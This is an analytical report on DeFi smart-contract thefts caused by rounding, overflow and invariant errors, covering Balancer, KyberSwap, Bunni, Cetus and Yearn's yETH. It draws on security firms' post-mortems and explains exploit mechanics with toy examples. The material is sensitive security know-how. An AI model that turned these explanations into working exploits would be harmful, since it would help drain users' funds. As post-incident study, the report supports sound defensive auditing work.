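BlockSec found that the attacker combined off-chain calculations with on-chain simulations to tune each swap's inputs to the target pool's current state. A separate helper contract did part of this work. BlockSec concluded that the contract's code came from Balancer's math library because its error messages followed Balancer's style. The attacker could therefore test trades on a working copy of the pool's arithmetic before making them. Barda and colleagues also attribute the attack's success to automation and "careful parameter tuning".

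This is literally an optimizer, and the tuning explains how an error that had no noticeable effect in years of customer use could empty pools within minutes. The evidence for the simulation is unusually good because the helper contract and the calls to it are on a public ledger, so anyone can replay the transactions and get the same numbers. The evidence for the off-chain calculation is less direct. Some values were already set when they reached the attacker's contract, so the attacker must have chosen them elsewhere, but the ledger doesn't show how. The attacker may have used a systematic search, a formula worked out by hand, or trial and error.

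A post-mortem can reveal even less about how the attacker found the flaw. They could have read the developers' comment or Trail of Bits' 2021 report, run a fuzzer, or asked an AI model to look for rounding errors, and the resulting transactions might have looked the same. The ledger doesn't record attempts that failed in a private simulation, so nobody can tell from it how long the search took. The transactions also don't show how close the attacker came to the largest possible profit. Finding that out would require a separate search for the most profitable attack, like the one in which Babel and colleagues found a way to make 123 ether where a trader had made 76.

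It is also unclear why the flaw went unused for four years. Many people may have tried and failed to make it profitable, or hardly anyone may have looked. Attackers had some reason to study this code, because BlockSec had traced a 2023 loss at Balancer to rounding down in its linear pools. But post-mortems start from a successful attack and leave out everyone who searched and gave up.

BlockSec also noticed that the attacker manipulated the pools in one transaction and withdrew the proceeds in another. It suggests the attacker did this to avoid detection, since the first transaction showed no immediate profit. This is a plausible guess about motive, whereas the finding about tuning is based on code and recorded calls.

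### Why the totals differ

Most published totals run from about $116 million to about $130 million, and the lowest was an early count. Rekt's *Balancer* describes how the estimates rose on the first morning. The security firm PeckShield announced losses of $70.8 million about 35 minutes after the first abnormal swaps. Lookonchain, which tracks blockchain wallets, soon reported $98 million and then $116.6 million. PeckShield's count eventually reached $128.64 million. Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) reports that the security firm Cyvers put the losses at about $128 million on the same day.

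Totals also depend on whose losses they include. Balancer's code is public, and other exchanges run their own copies, known as forks. CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis* counts about $113 million in losses from Balancer itself, $12.4 million from the fork Bex on the Berachain network, and $3.8 million from the fork Beets, for a total of about $130 million. A friendly trader intercepted most of the Bex money and promised to return it, so a total of what the thieves kept would exclude that money, even though it left the pools. Rekt could trace about $111 million and suggested that copycats and smaller networks made up the rest of PeckShield's figure.

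The time of day at which the stolen assets were priced may explain a few million dollars more. Inabinet's market summary for that day shows ether down 6.7% over 24 hours.

Balancer's post-mortem put the amount stolen at $121.1 million, according to AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*. This is probably the best single figure, since Balancer had more time and better records than the firms that counted the losses on the first day. The Block's *Balancer Labs to shut down after $128 million exploit* (2026) still used the early figure of $128 million the following March.

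### Copycats, forks and emergency pauses

Once the original attacker had found the flaw and worked out how to profit from it, imitators needed only to read the ledger to copy the attack. The difficulty of finding an error therefore protects a system only until somebody finds it. Rekt dates the first copycat transaction to 53 minutes after the first attack and reports that the helper contract's source code was publicly readable. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) describes copycats repeating the attack on other networks within minutes of the pattern becoming public. According to Rekt, the security firm Tikkala still saw copycat attacks a week later.

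The forks had inherited the flaw with the rest of the code. Inabinet cites a count of 27 forks, most of which held little money. Beets, on the Sonic network, lost about $3.4 million by this account, and Beethoven, on Optimism, lost $283,000.

Balancer could pause only some of its pools. Rekt reports that automated monitoring picked up the first abnormal swaps at 07:46 UTC and that emergency controls took effect within 20 minutes of the first alert. These controls froze the newest composable pools, known as version 6, which AMBCrypto says protected $19.3 million. Balancer could not pause the version 5 pools because its contracts allowed a pause only for a limited period after launch, and that period had expired. Such a limit keeps a company from freezing its customers' money at will, but here it left the old pools open to attackers who already knew how to empty them.

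The main theft was over before engineers identified the rounding error behind it. Barda and colleagues say the theft took less than 30 minutes, and Rekt says just over an hour. Certora's timeline begins at 07:45 UTC. Its staff noticed the attack half an hour later and identified the error at 10:30, when the diagnosis could help only the pools that were left. They also checked that Balancer's third version, V3, rounded correctly.

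Several networks intervened. According to Inabinet, the operators who process Polygon's transactions refused the attacker's, and Sonic changed the rules of its own token so that it could block wallets and empty the attacker's balance. Berachain stopped producing blocks. CertiK reports that about $1.4 million stayed frozen on Polygon, but on Sonic someone got around the wallet block, converted $3.3 million to ether and laundered it. Inabinet raises the objection that if network operators can freeze a thief's tokens, a regulator can order them to freeze anyone's.

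### Rescues and repayment

The largest recovery came from StakeWise, which issues osETH, one of the staked-ether tokens in the pools. As the issuer, it could destroy osETH in the attacker's wallets. AMBCrypto reports that StakeWise acted about 90 minutes after the attack began and recovered 73.5% of the stolen osETH (5,041 osETH, worth about $19 million). StakeWise also recovered all of the stolen osGNO, a related token, worth about $1.9 million.

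Other rescuers used the attackers' own methods. A pending transaction can be visible before it takes effect, so a fast program can copy it and run first. The firm Bitfinding took about $964,000 this way on Ethereum and returned it. Balancer had earlier adopted a standing agreement that offered rescuers 10% of the money they recovered, up to $1 million per rescue, if they identified themselves and returned everything. Some rescuers on Arbitrum gave up the reward by not identifying themselves.

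*[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, a proposal by Xeonus and 0xDanko to Balancer's token holders, lists about $3.9 million from these outside rescuers and another $4.1 million from an operation that Balancer carried out with Certora. That operation emptied meta-stable pools before any attacker got to them. The override had first appeared in this type of pool in July 2021. The $8 million total excludes about $19.7 million that StakeWise was to return to users directly.

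Balancer's headline figure for the rescue was much higher. AMBCrypto reports that $45.7 million was "protected or recovered" and that attackers still controlled $75.4 million, which is the $121.1 million stolen minus $45.7 million. However, the items it lists add up to roughly $45.7 million only if they include the $19.3 million in the paused pools, which was never stolen. If that money is left out of the subtraction, the attackers still had about $95 million. CertiK's figure is similar, about $96.4 million after freezes and returns, although it also covers forks. On 15 November the attacker sent 3,711 ether, worth about $11.7 million, through Tornado Cash, a service that hides where money came from.

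Xeonus and 0xDanko proposed to repay liquidity providers pool by pool, in the tokens that rescuers had saved, and in proportion to the shares each provider held just before the attack. Claimants would have to release Balancer from liability. A provider's repayment therefore depended on whether a rescuer had happened to reach their pool. In the discussion of the proposal, depositors in two other pools asked why they were getting nothing and were told that no recovery transactions had turned up for either pool.

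Many depositors withdrew their money before any settlement. AMBCrypto reports that the value held in Balancer fell by 58%, from $443 million to $186 million. This $257 million drop is about twice the amount stolen, which suggests that withdrawals shrank Balancer as much as the theft did. Inabinet mentions one customer who had been inactive for three years and withdrew $6.5 million within half an hour of the attack.

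On 23 March 2026 Balancer's co-founder Fernando Martinelli announced the closure of Balancer Labs, the company that had created the protocol. In *On the Future of Balancer*, he gave the attack as the first of several reasons, writing that it had created "real and ongoing legal exposure". The company also had no revenue of its own. The AMM was still earning fees at a rate of more than $1 million a year, and was to continue under its token holders and a foundation, with a smaller team and lower costs. Martinelli blamed Balancer's decline on its economic model and the "accumulated weight of security incidents", and did not think the technology had failed.

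## Rounding errors in concentrated liquidity: KyberSwap and Bunni

The Balancer attacker used rounding errors to lower the price of pool shares. In a pool with concentrated liquidity, an attacker can also use them to falsify the contract's record of the liquidity available at the current price. KyberSwap Elastic lost about $48 million this way in November 2023, and Bunni lost $8.4 million in September 2025.

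A false liquidity figure can break the round-trip property. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 A and 1,000 B and charges no fee. A trader who pays 1,000 A receives 500 B, and selling them back should return exactly 1,000 A. But if the contract counts its liquidity twice before the trade back, it prices that trade as if the pool held 4,000 A and 1,000 B, when it holds 2,000 A and 500 B. The 500 B then buys about 1,333 A, and the liquidity providers are 333 A short. If the contract overstated its liquidity by only 16.8%, the trader would still get back about 1,077 A.

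### Fees that turn into liquidity

KyberSwap Elastic, which Kyber Network launched in July 2022, took its basic design from Uniswap v3. In both exchanges, the available liquidity changes when the price crosses a tick where a provider's range begins or ends. Uniswap v3 sets trading fees aside as tokens, which earn nothing until the providers collect and reinvest them. KyberSwap's *Reinvestment Curve* explains that network costs could make frequent reinvestment too expensive for all but the largest providers. KyberSwap therefore turned each fee immediately into extra liquidity that covers every price from zero to infinity. The contract records this liquidity separately from the providers' own but prices trades with the sum of the two.

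Unlike in Uniswap v3, every KyberSwap trade therefore changed both the price and the liquidity. Suppose a trader pays an amount Δx into a reserve x, the other reserve is y, and the fee is a fraction f of the payment. The fee raises the liquidity from L to L + ΔL, where

(x + f·Δx)·y = (L + ΔL)².

Solving this exactly requires a square root, which is costly to compute on a blockchain, as ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the KyberSwap Elastic V2 Smart Contracts* (2023) notes. KyberSwap used an approximation instead:

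ΔL ≈ L·f·Δx / (2x).

The approximation is accurate when the fee is tiny compared with the reserve. With a 1% fee and a trade that moves the price by less than 5%, the fee is under 0.05% of the reserve. KyberSwap's documentation suggests splitting larger trades into steps that each move the price by less than 5%.

The new price depends on the new liquidity. If the price is the number of units paid in per unit bought, its square root is x / L, because x·y = L². After the trade, the square root is (x + Δx) / (L + ΔL). If the code rounds ΔL down, the divisor is too small, so the calculated price is too high.

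### A price on the wrong side of a boundary

KyberSwap's code used one calculation to test whether a trade would reach the next boundary and another to find the final price. It first worked out the payment needed to reach the boundary. If the trader paid less than that, the code assumed the trade would not reach the boundary and calculated the final price from the payment and the fee liquidity. BlockSec's *Yet Another Tragedy of Precision Loss* (2023) points to a comment in the code saying the fee liquidity should round up so that the price would round down, but the next line rounded the fee liquidity down.

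A toy pool shows the effect. It has x = 1,000 and L = 1,000, so the square root of the price is 1. The fee is 1%, and the next boundary is at 1.1505. A trader needs to pay 152 units to reach it but pays 151. The fee then adds 0.755 units of liquidity.

| Rounding of the 0.755 | Liquidity | Square root of the price | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000.755 | 1.1501 | Below the boundary |
| Up | 1,001 | 1.1499 | Below the boundary |
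| Down | 1,000 | 1.1510 | Above the boundary |

In the last row, the code has already treated the trade as falling short, but the price it calculates is past the boundary.

CertiK's *KyberSwap Elastic* explains that the contract updated its liquidity only when the new price exactly equaled the boundary price. A price just beyond the boundary did not trigger the update, so the contract kept counting the liquidity of a range the price had left. When the attacker then traded in the opposite direction, the price landed exactly on the boundary, and the contract added the range's liquidity again although it had never subtracted it.

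The attacker had created this range with a small deposit at a price far from the market's, where nobody else had deposited. In one pool that CertiK traced, the attacker first paid about 247 ETHx (a staked-ether token) for about 32,390 USDC (a dollar-backed coin), nearly all the USDC in the pool. After the double count, the attacker bought back all of that ETHx for less than 30 USDC, and could then repay their flash loan and keep most of the USDC.

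BlockSec's first analysis identified only manipulated ticks and double-counted liquidity. Its fuller analysis traced both to rounding, and a message from the attacker on 30 November supported this by mentioning precision loss. CertiK puts more weight on the code's inclusion of the fee in the liquidity used to calculate the final price. The two explanations are compatible, because including the fee created a number that needed rounding, and rounding it down carried the price over the boundary. Hacken's *KyberSwap's $47M Reentrancy Attack* instead attributes the loss to reentrancy, in which someone calls a contract again before it has finished updating its records. Neither BlockSec's nor CertiK's reconstruction depends on such a call, so Hacken's label is probably wrong.

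### How much searching the precision implies

The attacker targeted the boundary very precisely. BlockSec printed the boundary price and the manipulated price as 32-digit integers, and their first 22 digits are the same, so the check failed by far less than 0.00000000001%. In CertiK's example, the attacker paid about 244 ETHx, one smallest unit less than the amount needed to reach the boundary. Someone picking a payment of up to that size at random would have had about one chance in 244 quintillion of choosing it.

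This rules out luck, but it does not show that the search was long. As BlockSec notes, the amount needed follows from a formula in the contract, so anyone could calculate it before trading. Trial and error would also have been quick. A larger payment generally moves the price further, so an attacker could use binary search, which repeatedly tests the middle of an interval and discards the half that cannot contain the answer. It can find one value among 244 quintillion in 68 trials.

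The right amount of liquidity was probably harder to find. A payment one unit short does not always overshoot, because the result depends on which fractions the code discards. BlockSec found that the attacker added liquidity and then removed some to reach a precise total, but it could not fully work out how the attacker chose that total. The starting price looked random to BlockSec.

US prosecutors have charged a Canadian, Andean Medjedovic, with the theft. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Canadian National Charged With Stealing Approximately $65 Million in Cryptocurrency* alleges that he calculated "precise combinations of trades" to make the market maker "glitch", in his own word, and drained 77 pools on six blockchains. CoinChapter's *US Charges Canadian Hacker in $65M KyberSwap, Indexed Thefts* adds that he allegedly planned the attack for months. The charges are unproven. The attacker,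 whoever it was, probably used a program, because tuning trades for 77 pools by hand would have been slow.

### The flaw reported in April 2023

On 17 April 2023, seven months before the theft, a bug bounty hunter known as 100proof reported another way to make KyberSwap count liquidity twice. The pools held about $100 million at the time. CTFIOT's *Saving $100M at risk in KyberSwap Elastic* reproduces 100proof's account.

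KyberSwap stored the current tick and the nearest range boundary at or below it. 100proof found that a small trade across a boundary and a small trade back could leave these two records one tick apart. The pool could then count liquidity deposited at that boundary twice, once on deposit and again when the next trade crossed a boundary that the price had already reached. Kyber's engineers traced the mismatch to the return trade, which the code processed in two parts. The second part was too small to change the stored price, but the code still recalculated the current tick, which raised it by one.

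100proof used trial and error and a binary search on a simulated copy of the blockchain to find suitable amounts, and submitted a working attack without knowing its root cause. A search can therefore find a way to exploit a numerical flaw before the searcher understands the flaw. But this search was narrow, because 100proof had already studied concentrated liquidity in depth and knew which faulty state to aim for.

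Kyber Network blocked new deposits, which was enough to stop the attack, and asked providers to withdraw. Deposits fell from $108 million to under $5 million, Khaitan reports in *KyberSwap Discovers Critical Bug In ‘Elastic’ AMM*. The company agreed to pay 100proof about $1.1 million in its own token. 100proof notes that formal reward programs often pay up to 10% of the possible damage, about $10 million in this case, but usually cap the amount.

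The narrow repair made the code recalculate the current tick only if the price had changed, and 100proof confirmed that it stopped the reported attack. Kyber relaunched the pools in May, and 100proof decided to invest in them. But the relaunched contract still depended on the price landing exactly on a boundary, and it rounded fee liquidity in the wrong direction. ChainSecurity, which audited the new code, had noticed that a payment just large enough to reach a price limit led to a less precise calculation. Kyber corrected the case where the payment equaled the amount needed, but in November the attacker paid one unit less than that amount.

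100proof's account also explained how someone could use double-counted liquidity to empty a pool. In its hypothetical example, a pool holds 1,000 ether and 2 million USDC. A borrower sells 5,000 ether to the pool, which drives the price of ether from $2,000 to about $1, and then uses double-counted liquidity to buy all 6,000 ether for about 6,000 USDC. This explanation was public six months before the theft. The attacker may have learned from it or found the idea independently.

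### Bunni's idle and active balances

Bunni ran on Uniswap v4, which lets outside developers attach their own code to a pool. It automatically moved liquidity between price ranges according to a liquidity distribution function, a formula for how much liquidity belongs at each price. BlockSec's *#8 Bunni Incident* (2026) explains that Bunni redistributed the liquidity whenever the average price had moved far enough, which could leave a surplus of one token. Bunni called this surplus the idle balance and the rest, which was available for trading, the active balance.

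Bunni also kept some of its tokens in outside vaults that paid interest, so its total holdings kept changing. For this reason the contract did not store a liquidity figure but calculated a new one for each trade. For each token, it divided the active balance b by the amount d of that token that one unit of liquidity requires at the current price. It then used the smaller result:

L = min(b₀ / d₀, b₁ / d₁).

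The scarcer token therefore determines the liquidity of the whole pool.

When someone withdrew, the contract reduced the total and idle balances in proportion to the shares redeemed. It rounded down the reduction in the idle balance, which left the idle balance slightly too high and the active balance slightly too low. The developers chose this direction deliberately, because a lower active balance means less liquidity, so each trade moves the price further and the trader gets a worse deal. BlockSec notes that the choice assumed the two tokens' balances would stay fairly even. In that case, both estimates of L are close together, and an error of one unit makes almost no difference.

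### Forty-four small withdrawals

Suppose a pool holds 1,000,000 units of a token, of which 999,972 are idle and 28 are active. Someone withdraws 2 units, or two millionths of the pool. The idle balance should fall by 1.999944, but the code rounds this down to 1. The pool now has 999,998 units, of which 999,971 are idle and 27 are active. The withdrawal took 0.0002% of the pool but reduced the active balance by 3.6%.

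Bunni's attacker repeated this kind of step. According to The Block's *Bunni cites smart contract rounding error for $8.4 million flash loan exploit* (2025), they borrowed 3 million USDT, another dollar-backed coin, and traded until a pool's active USDC balance was only 28 of the coin's smallest units. They then made 44 small withdrawals, which cut that balance by 85.7%, to 4 units. BlockSec calculates that these withdrawals redeemed only about nine billionths of the pool's shares. The security firm Halborn reports that the pool's calculated liquidity fell by 84.4%.

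Low liquidity gave the attacker a poor price on the next trade, as the developers had intended, but the attacker could make up for this by trading back. They first spent a large amount of USDT on USDC, which pushed the price to an extreme level. At that price USDC no longer gave the smaller estimate, so the code switched to the estimate based on USDT. The calculated liquidity jumped, and the attacker sold a little USDC for a large amount of USDT. BlockSec says the liquidity returned to a normal level, whereas Halborn puts the increase at 16.8%, which would reverse only a small part of the 84.4% fall. Either increase would favor the attacker when trading back.

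Other explanations circulated at first. QuillAudits, an auditing firm, blamed a precision error in the liquidity distribution function during trades. Rekt's *Bunni* relays a similar theory from Victor Tran of KyberSwap. In its post-mortem, which The Block quotes, Bunni blamed the idle-balance update in the withdrawal code. Bunni also found that changing the rounding there stopped the exploit, which is good evidence for its explanation. The early theories were partly right, because the jump in liquidity came from the calculation that uses the distribution function.

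Halborn agrees that the error was in the withdrawal code but thinks the developers got the rounding direction wrong by accident. BlockSec, citing Bunni's post-mortem, describes the direction as intentional, and Bunni wrote that all the rounding directions were "safe in isolation". The developers are better placed than Halborn to know what they intended.

### A crossed boundary and a long sequence

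In KyberSwap, the size of the rounding error hardly mattered. The code made a comparison between a price and a boundary, which has only two possible results, so an error in the 23rd digit could do as much damage as a large one. More decimal places would have made the error smaller but not harmless, because the attacker could still have calculated the right payment. In Bunni, however, the error's size relative to the balance was crucial.

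KyberSwap's rounding was wrong even for a single trade, while Bunni's was safe for a single withdrawal and became dangerous when the attacker combined 44 withdrawals with trades in both directions. The specification gaps also differed. KyberSwap's code contradicted a comment that stated the right rule, so a reviewer could have found the error by comparing the two. Bunni's code followed its developers' rule, but the rule failed when one balance was nearly empty, a scenario Bunni's fuzz tests had not covered.

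Storing liquidity and recalculating it each have a weakness. KyberSwap kept a running count that a single missed subtraction could corrupt. Bunni recalculated liquidity for every trade, but the result depended on balances that an attacker could manipulate.

A search program could probably have approached Bunni's flaw step by step more easily than KyberSwap's. Repeated withdrawals gradually lowered Bunni's active balance, so a program could have measured its progress by tracking that balance. In KyberSwap, a payment a thousand units short of the boundary might have looked as harmless as one a million units short. A blind search would have had little to guide it, but someone who suspected that boundaries were fragile, as 100proof did, could test one directly.

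### Repayment and closure

The Block's *KyberSwap plans to offer victims treasury grants after $48.8 million exploit* reports that KyberSwap confirmed a loss of $48.8 million, after early estimates of $47 million. CertiK also puts the total at about $47 million, but its figures for individual networks add up to only about $41 million. Arbitrum and Optimism had the largest losses, at $16.8 million and $15.5 million. BlockSec attributes the thefts to several attackers, and CertiK counts three accounts. Prosecutors attribute the full $48.8 million to Medjedovic. CertiK's count is compatible with the charges because one person can control several accounts.

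KyberSwap offered the attacker 10% of the money for returning the rest. According to prosecutors, Medjedovic instead demanded control of the protocol in exchange for returning about half of the money. KyberSwap then set up grants for its users, and Hacken reports that everyone who applied received the full amount they had lost.

Bunni also offered its attacker 10%, but the stolen money had already gone through Tornado Cash. Bunni reopened withdrawals after the security firm Cyfrin had tested them, but kept deposits and trading paused. Its developers had reversed the rounding of the idle balance but said it was "unclear if this change will introduce new attack vectors". The new rounding can overstate the active balance, and therefore the liquidity, which the old rounding was meant to prevent. Bunni never relaunched, so the question was left unresolved. BlockSec reports that Bunni declared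 bankruptcy on 23 October 2025, and Dynamis LLP's *Bunni DEX Hack* attributes the shutdown to the attack.

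## Truncated numbers and broken invariants: Cetus, yETH and Balancer V1

The thefts from KyberSwap and Bunni began with errors smaller than one unit. Cetus, a concentrated-liquidity exchange on the Sui blockchain, lost about $223 million on 22 May 2025 because its code dropped the first digits of a number, an error nearly as large as the number itself. In November 2025 an attacker took about $9 million from two pools that traded yETH, a token from the investment service Yearn, after the main pool's stored figures no longer matched its real position.

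### An overflow check with the wrong threshold

A liquidity provider at Cetus chooses a price range and an amount of liquidity L, and the contract calculates the deposit. If the range lies above the current price and its ends have the square-root prices s₀ and s₁, the provider owes

L·(s₁ − s₀) / (s₀·s₁)

units of one token. Cetus stores square-root prices as integers with 64 binary digits after the point. To keep the result in scale, the code multiplies the numerator by 2⁶⁴ before dividing, which it does by moving the binary digits 64 places to the left. Cyfrin explains that Cetus relies on a shared library called integer-mate for its 256-bit arithmetic.

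A 256-bit number can be shifted this way without losing bits only if it is below 2¹⁹². Move, the language of Sui's contracts, aborts a transaction when an addition or multiplication overflows, but like Solidity it does not check left shifts, so the library had its own check. Dedaub's *The Cetus AMM $200M Hack* (2025) shows that this check used the wrong threshold, a number written in binary as 64 ones followed by 192 zeros. That is close to the largest number 256 bits can hold, so most numbers that were too large for the shift passed the check.

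The same mistake is easier to see in decimal. Suppose a register holds eight digits and the code multiplies its contents by 100. Any number from 1,000,000 upward is too large, but the faulty check rejects only numbers above 99,000,000, so 1,000,003 passes. The product should be 100,000,300, but the register keeps only the last eight digits, which leaves 300. If the code then divides by 5,000 and rounds up, it calculates a required deposit of 1 instead of 20,001.

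Cetus's code also rounded deposits up, the correct direction, so the attacker had to pay one unit instead of nothing. In the transaction Dedaub studied, the attacker was credited with a liquidity figure 35 digits long for that unit. Cetus reports that the attacker used a flash swap to push a pool's price down, opened a position in a higher range, and then withdrew the pool's reserves in several rounds. In Dedaub's example, the attacker had about 5.7 million SUI, the network's own currency, left after repaying the flash swap. A deposit followed by a withdrawal should never return more than the provider put in, so testing this property at extreme values could have exposed the flaw.

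The digits left after the shift determine the payment, so most large numbers would not have worked. The attacker needed a product that exceeded the limit and left only a small remainder. Dedaub concludes that the attacker calculated the values precisely, partly with functions in Cetus's own contract. As with KyberSwap, the formula was in the target's code, so the precision is not evidence of a long search.

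### The library's review history

Auditors had found almost the same flaw two years earlier. Cetus first wrote its exchange for Aptos, another blockchain that uses Move. Aptos had no built-in 256-bit integers at the time, so the developers wrote their own. In early 2023 the security firm OtterSec reported that the code shifted a number left without first checking its size, and recommended a checked shift. According to Dedaub, the change solved the problem on Aptos.

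A couple of months later, Cetus moved the code to Sui, which does have 256-bit integers. The developers rewrote the checked shift and introduced the wrong threshold. OtterSec and MoveBit audited the Sui version and missed the error. A third firm, Zellic, reported only informational findings in April 2025, a month before the theft. Dedaub suggests that the math library may have been outside the scope of these audits, or that reviewers trusted the built-in integers. Jain reports in *Cetus DEX releases post-mortem, outlines recovery plan following $223M exploit* that Cetus said the flaw was also distinct from a problem earlier audits had raised with the largest 64-bit number.

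Cetus repaired the check with a small change. It set the threshold to 2¹⁹² and made the check reject any number at or above it, according to an analysis by the security firm SlowMist that ChainCatcher reposted.

Cetus blamed an open-source library, according to The Block's *Sui DEX Cetus says overlooked flaw in open-source library*. Sui called the flaw "a bug in a Cetus math library", which is more informative because the repaired code is in a repository under Cetus's own name. BlockSec's *#1 Cetus Incident* (2026) ranks the theft as the largest of 2025 in decentralized finance (financial services run through smart contracts). Blockworks reports that about $162 million, or 73% of the loss, remained frozen in two Sui wallets on 26 May. The attacker had already converted the rest to ether.

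### The yETH pool's weighted formula

The yETH pool held eight tokens that represent staked ether, and each yETH token was a share of the pool. *Deep Dive* (nolan, 2025) describes the pool's formula as an extension of Curve's, which assumes a pool should ideally hold equal amounts of each token. Yearn's version gives each token a target weight, from 2.5% to 25% of the pool.

The contract first multiplies each token's balance by its exchange rate to get a value in ether, called the virtual balance. Let xᵢ be the virtual balance of token i, wᵢ its weight, n the number of tokens, and σ the sum of the virtual balances. D is the invariant and is also meant to equal the number of yETH shares. The formula measures how lopsided the pool is with a product term, π, which multiplies one factor for each token:

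π = ∏ (D·wᵢ / xᵢ)^(n·wᵢ).

The invariant, as BlockSec's *#5 Yearn Finance Incident* gives it, is then

A·σ + D = A·D + D·π,

where A combines the amplification settings into one number. If every token is at its target weight, π equals 1 and D equals σ. As one token becomes scarce, π grows and D falls below σ, so the pool counts a lopsided collection of tokens as worth fewer shares.

With two equally weighted tokens, this is Egorov's StableSwap formula, with A in place of his 4A. At A = 450, the yETH pool's setting, a pool of 999 coins of one kind and 1 of the other has a product term of about 144 and a D of about 759. If the contract mistakenly sets the product term to zero, D rises to about 1,002. The pool then behaves almost like a constant-sum pool, in which imbalance between the coins doesn't lower D, so anyone who deposits more of the plentiful coin receives too many shares.

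### Stored figures that drifted apart

Calculating all this for every transaction would be expensive, so the contract stored the virtual balances, their sum, the product term and D. A deposit multiplied the stored product term by a correction factor, while a proportional withdrawal recalculated it from the stored balances. If the product term became zero, deposits left it at zero, but the next proportional withdrawal could restore it.

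The stored D had a similar weakness. ChainSecurity's *Yearn YearnYETH Audit* (June 2023) describes how the pool creates or destroys yETH in a staking contract "to keep the total supply and D in sync". The staking contract holds yETH for users who want to earn the interest. But ainta (2025), in *Yearn Finance Exploit Analysis (Nov'25)*, found that the pool never read the actual number of yETH tokens and that no check required it to match D. The two were already out of sync before the attack, when the staking contract alone held about 2,960 yETH and the pool recorded a total of 2,927. Nobody had yet profited from the difference.

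A third gap was in the check on the pool's balance. Under the design, the contract should accept a change only if each token stays within a set band around its target weight or moves closer to that weight, but the deposit code checked only the tokens being deposited. An attacker could therefore repeatedly deposit some tokens and withdraw a proportional share of all eight, depleting the pool's holdings of the others. According to BlockSec's figures, the pool's holdings of three tokens fell by more than 98% this way.

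### A solver that overshot

Yearn's contract approximated D step by step, as Curve's does. It rearranged the invariant as

D = (A·σ − D·π) / (A − 1),

put its current estimates of D and π into the right-hand side, and so obtained a new estimate of D. It then multiplied π by the eighth power of the ratio between the new and old estimates, and repeated both steps until D hardly changed. This is simpler than Newton's method because it ignores the slope of the curve. In a very lopsided pool, each estimate can overshoot by more than the last.

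In BlockSec's replay of the first damaging deposit, the estimate of D jumped from about 2,514 to about 10,926, then fell to less than a five-hundredth of that. After the fall, the code multiplied the product term by the ratio of the new estimate to the previous one eight times, once per token, using integer division each time. Together, these steps divided the term by more than 10²¹. In ainta's trace the term was about 449, stored with 18 decimal places as an integer of about 4.49 × 10²⁰, so the division rounded it down to zero. The solver then returned a value of D that ignored the imbalance, and the pool issued too many shares to the attacker.

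A later recalculation with a restored product term lowered D again. In ainta's trace, the first of these corrections reduced D from about 10,950 to 9,985. The contract destroyed the surplus yETH, as its design required, but took it all from the staking contract. The attacker kept their own yETH and exchanged it for real tokens. BlockSec attributes about $8.1 million of the loss to three rounds of this.

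The attacker now held more yETH than the pool's recorded total. Redeeming that total brought D to zero, although the attacker and other holders still owned yETH. The contract treated the empty pool as a new one and ran its setup code again, without the test of target weights. The attacker then deposited 16 of the smallest units, and the contract valued them at 16 after rounding down. Because the deposit was lopsided, the product term came to about 913. The solver had to subtract 16 × 913 = 14,608 from 450 × 16 = 7,200, but the contract's integers cannot be negative. The code subtracted without the usual check, so the result wrapped around to a number near 2²⁵⁶. The contract created about 2.35 × 10⁵⁶ smallest units of yETH. The attacker sold some for ether in a separate Curve pool, which accounts for the remaining $0.9 million.

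ainta writes that the invariant has no valid solution for a deposit like this, but with exact numbers it always has one. The equation requires (A − 1)·D + D·π to equal A·σ, and the left-hand side rises steadily from zero as D grows, so the two sides meet exactly once. For a two-coin pool of 9,999 and 1 with A = 450, the answer is about 4,600. A solver that starts from the guess 10,000 nevertheless has to subtract about 25 million from 4.5 million in its first step. The formula works for this pool, but the method of solving it does not.

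### Yearn's account and Check Point's

According to The Defiant's *Yearn Finance Suffers $9 Million Exploit*, Yearn attributed the theft to a "low-level numerical bug" combined with a "high-level invariant-management issue". A summary of Yearn's full post-mortem, republished by MEXC (2025), gives the same sequence as BlockSec: the solver diverged, the product term fell to zero, the attacker emptied the pool, and an unsafe subtraction created the huge amount of yETH. Vora, Lei and colleagues (2026), of OpenZeppelin, also say that the attacker pushed the solver outside the domain it was designed for.

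Check Point published a different explanation two days after the attack. *The $9M yETH Exploit* (Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) argues that the contract failed to clear its stored balances when the last shares left the pool. Rounding residues had supposedly built up over repeated deposits and withdrawals, and the setup code then counted these phantom balances as part of the attacker's tiny deposit.

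The evidence favors Yearn's account. In BlockSec's replay, the stored sum and product term were both zero once the pool was empty, and the attacker's own deposit fully accounts for the sum of 16 that the setup code used. Rounding residues would also be far too small to produce 10⁵⁶ units without the wrapped subtraction. Barda and colleagues were still right to suspect the stored figures, because a product term of zero in a pool full of tokens let the attacker take the first $8.1 million.

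BlockSec tested two other popular explanations. One was that the attack depended on the contract rounding powers up in some places and down in others. BlockSec changed the code to round them all down, and the attack still worked. The other was that the product term reached zero because a subtraction wrapped around. In the replay, the subtraction gave a small positive result, and the integer divisions that followed truncated the product term to zero.

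Yearn listed five root causes. BlockSec regroups them into two defects (the unsafe arithmetic and the setup code that could run again) and two design choices that were harmless without those defects. The regrouping shows that locking the setup code would have saved only the last $0.9 million. BlockSec doesn't count the incomplete weight test as a root cause, but ainta does. ainta's list seems better here, because the test was supposed to prevent the imbalance that the attacker created.

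In banteg's *Codex transcript 019ddf0c yETH exploit analysis*, an AI coding agent given only the code found the unsafe subtraction after repeated prompting, but missed most of the steps the attacker used to reach it.

*YIP-90* (0xPickles, 2025), a proposal that Yearn's token holders approved, reports a loss of 3,157 ether and a recovery of 857. The treasury gave up its claim to about 335 of the recovered ether, or 39%. Yearn had promised to divide recovered money in proportion to holdings, so a 39% share implies that other holders probably bore more of the loss than Yearn did. However, the post-mortem summary says most of the loss fell on the protocol's own funds. Under the plan, users could leave with about 30% of their money or wait while income from about 1,600 ether of Yearn's treasury slowly repaid them.

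### A minimum that applied only at setup

On 31 August 2026 an attacker took about $234,000 from a pool of the Balancer V1 type. In this design, Balancer's first, each token has a weight, and the invariant is the product of the reserves, each raised to the power of its weight. The design has no iterative solver and no stored invariant that could become outdated. The attacker reduced the pool's reserves to a few of the smallest units, and the pool then rounded a required payment to a single unit.

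Suppose an equally weighted pool without fees holds 3 A and 880 B, and a trader wants 280 B. The exact price is 3 × 280 / 600 = 1.4 A. The code charges 1 A whether it rounds down or to the nearest whole number, and the product of the reserves falls from 2,640 to 2,400.

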